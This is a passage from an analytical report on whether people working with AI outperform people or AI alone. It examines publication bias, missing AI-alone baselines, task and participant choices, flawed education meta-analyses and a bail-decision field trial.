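A slope of 1.96 means an experiment with a standard error of 0.3 would typically show an augmentation about 0.4 higher than one with a standard error of 0.1. The typical standard error in the 2024 data is roughly 0.17, so extending the line to a standard error of zero would cut the average augmentation from 0.64 to about 0.3. This correction is crude, but it suggests that AI may help people considerably less than the published average implies.

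Vaccaro and colleagues chose not to adjust their estimates because they wanted to preserve the original data and because correction methods can overcorrect. Those are good reasons not to replace the main estimate, but an adjusted figure beside it would have shown readers how much the correction might change the result.

The synergy results are only partly reassuring. The 2024 confidence interval rules out a slope as steep as the one for augmentation, but not a moderate slope in either direction. The same crude correction would put average synergy at about +0.2 at one end of that interval and −0.4 at the other. The 2026 p-value of 0.098 is above the usual 5% threshold, but many reviewers use 10% because Egger's test often misses real asymmetry, and the result would count as asymmetry by that standard. Vaccaro and colleagues give no slope with that p-value, so it is unclear whether the smaller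 experiments had larger gains or larger losses.

### Why the tests disagree

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that the two outcomes differ because researchers and journals care mainly about whether AI helps people. A paper may be hard to publish if people did no better with the AI assistant than alone, but nobody may have checked whether the combination also beat the AI alone.

Part of the difference could also come from the way g works. The usual formula for its standard error includes g itself:

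SE² = (n₁ + n₂) / (n₁n₂) + g² / [2(n₁ + n₂)]

With 50 people in each condition, the standard error is 0.20 if g is 0 and 0.24 if g is 2. Larger effects therefore have larger standard errors even when the experiments are the same size. Most augmentation effects are positive, so this produces a positive slope between effect size and standard error without any publication bias. Synergy effects lie on both sides of zero, so large gains and large losses roughly cancel out in the slope.

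The choice of baseline biases estimates of synergy slightly downward, most of all in small experiments. This could hide some publication bias in favour of gains, though probably not much.

Small experiments can have larger effects for reasons other than publication bias. A study with 20 specialists might use a carefully designed tool, while a study with 500 online workers uses a simple one. Egger's test can detect that effect sizes vary with the precision of the studies, but it cannot identify the cause. When true effects vary as much as they do here, a few unusual experiments can create or hide that relationship.

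### Could publication bias have produced the loss?

Vaccaro and colleagues also give an argument that does not depend on these tests. They expect any publication bias to favour experiments in which combining people and AI produced significant gains, so they consider it unlikely that such a bias explains the average loss.

The evidence of bias in augmentation, the combination's gain over people alone, supports this argument, because a preference for publishing experiments in which AI helps people would make the measured shortfall too small. Suppose people score 70%, the AI scores 80% and the combination's true score is 77%. If the experiment is more likely to be published when the combination happens to score 79%, the published result overstates augmentation by two points and understates the loss relative to the AI by the same amount.

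The assumption that gains are easier to publish is the weak point. Failures can be interesting too, especially when most people expect success, as the researchers surveyed for the group's first count did. In the review file from Nature Human Behaviour, a referee listed five earlier papers that discuss a possible lack of complementarity between people and AI, and five others by researchers who argue for complementarity, so both kinds of work were being read.

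Losses also get published through research on over-reliance. To show that a new interface stops people from following bad AI advice, researchers need a comparison group that does follow such advice. The paper succeeds if the new interface works, but the comparison group also contributes an effect size to the meta-analysis, which may well be a loss.

Many other papers studied explanations, trust or confidence displays and reported the AI's accuracy as background. Whether the combination beat the AI probably had little effect on whether these papers were published, so publication bias in their synergy results should be weak in either direction. Publication bias is therefore unlikely to explain the whole loss, but the argument that it could only have made the loss look smaller is too strong.

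### The missing scores for AI alone

A funnel plot cannot reveal comparisons that researchers never made. Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the 2026 data scored the AI alone, and Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that those 54 may differ systematically from the rest.

The missing scores could bias the estimate in either direction. An AI is easiest to test alone when the task has a fixed answer and the AI can complete it without help. Those are often decision tasks, on which generative AI tends to be well ahead of people and combinations tend to do worse than the better partner. The experiments without AI scores may include more open-ended work, where a person has more to add. If so, the estimate of −0.35 overstates the typical loss.

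Researchers may leave out the score of the AI working alone because it would make a good result look worse. Vaccaro and colleagues warned in 2024 that in many studies of generative AI, the AI alone might work better and faster than the participants, who were typically online workers. If the missing scores are mostly high, human-AI combinations fall further behind the better partner, on average, than the published figure shows.

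If every experiment counted equally, an average synergy of only about +0.05 in the other 397 experiments would bring the overall average to zero. If their average were −0.5, the overall loss would be close to half a standard deviation. Researchers could fill many of these gaps cheaply by giving the original tasks to the same model, if it is still available, and having the same judges score its answers.

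Leaving out tasks that one partner cannot do alone almost certainly lowers the estimate. A combination that completes a task neither partner could do alone is the clearest case of synergy, but it has no baseline from which to calculate g.

### Tasks, designs and participants

Researchers' choice of tasks also affects the average. One of the journal's referees noted that studies tend to focus on tasks where AI can perform well. This is understandable, since few people would build an assistant for a task that AI does badly, and a large set of cases with known answers makes it easier both to train a model and to score participants. Combinations tended to fall short where the AI was the better partner, so this focus probably makes the average synergy lower than it would be in a random sample of work that people and AI might share.

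Tasks selected this way may still resemble those for which organizations use AI, since a hospital is also more likely to buy a system that reads scans well than one that reads them badly. Vaccaro and colleagues say only that the tasks, processes and participants in their data may not match those outside the laboratory, and nobody has a complete list of real uses to compare them with.

In nearly all the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, a person made the final decision. This probably produces less synergy than other arrangements, such as combining independent judgments statistically. Berger and colleagues call synergy well documented for that method. But in practice people often make the final decision, and the law sometimes requires it, so the estimate may fairly reflect how organizations use AI but understate what they could achieve with it.

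Most experiments give no outcome feedback, which probably also lowers the synergy they measure. In the May 2026 version of their reanalysis, Berger and colleagues report that the association between feedback and synergy remained positive when they added each of the 2024 moderators to their models. This makes it less likely that relative accuracy explains the whole association.

In the 2024 data, 164 of the 370 effect sizes came from online crowdworkers, who do short tasks for small payments. Their average synergy was −0.29 (95% confidence interval −0.50 to −0.08), compared with −0.14 (−0.38 to 0.10) for other participants. The difference was not statistically significant. If it is real, the large share of crowdworkers lowers the overall average by only about 0.07. In the 2026 data, crowdworkers also gained less than other participants from AI help (p < 0.001).

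Crowdworkers might do worse because they know less about the task or because they have less reason to take care. The 2024 results give little support to the first explanation, since average synergy was −0.23 for both experts and non-experts. On the second, someone who is paid the same whatever they answer has little reason to look for an AI's mistakes, and Vaccaro and colleagues mention that the studies differed in how they paid participants and checked their attention.

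These choices interact, so adding up their separate effects would be misleading. For example, a study of crowdworkers is also likely to use a short task with known answers. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of design choices in more than 100 papers, called for common frameworks to help researchers choose tasks, AI systems and measures more rigorously and build on one another's results. Most of the identifiable choices seem to make the 2024 estimate more negative than it would be with a broader set of tasks and designs, while publication bias and missing AI scores could make it less negative.

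### Weak studies and the education audit

A meta-analysis can also be wrong because the studies in it are poor. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes how Patrick O'Neill, a community college professor in Indiana, audited 14 of the 39 meta-analyses that report substantial benefits from AI in education. He found impossible statistics, references to nonexistent papers and conclusions that went beyond the data.

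Some of the comparisons could not have isolated the effect of AI. In one study, nursing students who spent three hours a week with an instructor using AI did better than students who had no study sessions. O'Neill also found that two-thirds of journals' calls for papers on AI in education specifically invited research on its benefits, a bias that starts before anyone submits a paper.

NEPC's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*, a blog post by the education researcher Ben Williamson, quotes O'Neill's conclusion that none of the audited meta-analyses had "a coherent construct" or sufficiently assessed publication bias. The first criticism means that the meta-analyses averaged things too different to combine. Beth Tipton, a specialist in meta-analysis at Northwestern University, compared this to asking whether mathematics education works without saying how anyone teaches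 it. The same objection applies, to some extent, to a single average for all human-AI combinations.

In a larger reanalysis, *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, František Bartoš and coauthors examined 1,840 effect sizes from 67 meta-analyses. They found similar problems, including extreme variation between studies and strong evidence of severe publication bias.

These findings matter for AutoAnalysis because four of the twelve reviews that supplied its first papers were about education. AutoAnalysis took only lists of studies from the reviews and extracted the data again, so errors in the reviews' calculations would not affect its results, but flaws in the original studies could.

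One of the four, a 2025 meta-analysis by Deng and colleagues, reported that ChatGPT improved students' results by an average of 0.70. *Color Me Confounded* (Lawson, Martella and colleagues, 2026) examined the meta-analysis's 62 studies, which contain 63 comparisons between students with and without ChatGPT. It checked whether both groups had the same kind of instruction, practice with the test and amount of study time.

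| Were the groups matched on all three? | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Clearly yes | 6 |
| Clearly no, on at least one | 20 |
| Too little information | 37 |

Instruction differed clearly between the groups in 19 comparisons, and in 18 of those the ChatGPT group had the advantage, such as feedback that the other group did not get. Lawson and colleagues also examined a second meta-analysis, by Wang and Fan, which its journal retracted in April 2026. That meta-analysis was not one of AutoAnalysis's twelve sources, but 31 of the 51 articles in it also appear in the review by Deng and colleagues, so AutoAnalysis would have considered them anyway.

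Studies on the starting list could still be excluded from the final data. AutoAnalysis requires scores that people achieved while working with AI, whereas a good study of learning tests students after taking the AI away. Most of the education studies should therefore have failed its eligibility rules. In seven of the 63 comparisons, however, students used ChatGPT during the final test. Lawson and colleagues rightly treat this as a flaw in a study of learning, but it meets AutoAnalysis's requirement that people use AI while being scored.

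The main risk is that an AI agent mistook an unaided test for joint performance, or accepted a comparison in which the ChatGPT group had other advantages. Either error would mostly affect the augmentation average of 0.53, probably making it too high. It would affect synergy much less, because measuring synergy requires testing ChatGPT alone, which researchers studying whether students learned something have little reason to do. The education audit therefore adds to the doubts about how much AI helps people, but gives little evidence about whether combinations fall short of the better partner.

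### From laboratory sessions to daily work

The laboratory and online studies behind the 2024 average differ from ordinary work in ways that could raise or lower synergy. Participants usually see much the same information as the AI, while a doctor can also talk to the patient and a judge can hear from the lawyers. That extra knowledge gives people more chances to correct the AI. But a busy professional may spend less time on each case than a participant does and check the AI's answer less carefully.

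Some evidence from outside the laboratory comes from courts. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decided whether to require cash bail from people who had been arrested. In randomly selected cases, the judge saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a scoring formula based on age and criminal history.

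Accuracy was hard to measure because nobody could observe how people would have behaved under a decision they did not receive. If the judge demanded bail from someone, the researchers could not know whether that person would have returned to court without it. They therefore could not calculate the judge's error rate with or without the formula, but random assignment let them estimate the difference between the two rates. The share of people who would have behaved well without bail should be the same in both groups, so it cancels out when the researchers subtract one rate from the other.

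The formula decided no cases alone in the trial, but its recommendation was available for every case, so the researchers could calculate the best and worst error rates consistent with the data. Even with this uncertainty, the formula alone made significantly more errors than the judge in predicting missed court dates and new violent crime. It tended to recommend bail for people who did not need it. A large language model deciding alone also did worse than the judge.

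Seeing the recommendations did not make the judge more accurate and barely changed the decisions. The judge agreed with the formula in 69.9% of cases without seeing its recommendation and 75.5% after seeing it. In the 2024 meta-analysis, combinations usually gained when the person was the better partner, but this trial found no clear gain. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) likewise concludes from a review of criminal justice research that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. One trial with a simple formula is weak evidence about generative AI in other jobs, but it suggests that laboratory gains over people alone may not carry over to settings where professionals have other information and set ways of working.

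No field study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured people alone, AI alone and the combination in routine work. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) comes close. It compared three kinds of team on a real research task, checking whether published results in quantitative social science could be reproduced. AI-assisted teams did better than AI-led teams but no better than human-only teams. The AI-led teams still had human members, so their results don't measure AI alone.

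An employer could obtain all three scores without letting the AI make any decisions. The system would record the AI's answer for every case but show it to staff in only a random half. Once the correct answers were known, the employer could score the AI on the same cases as the staff, as long as the correct answers did not depend on what the staff had decided.
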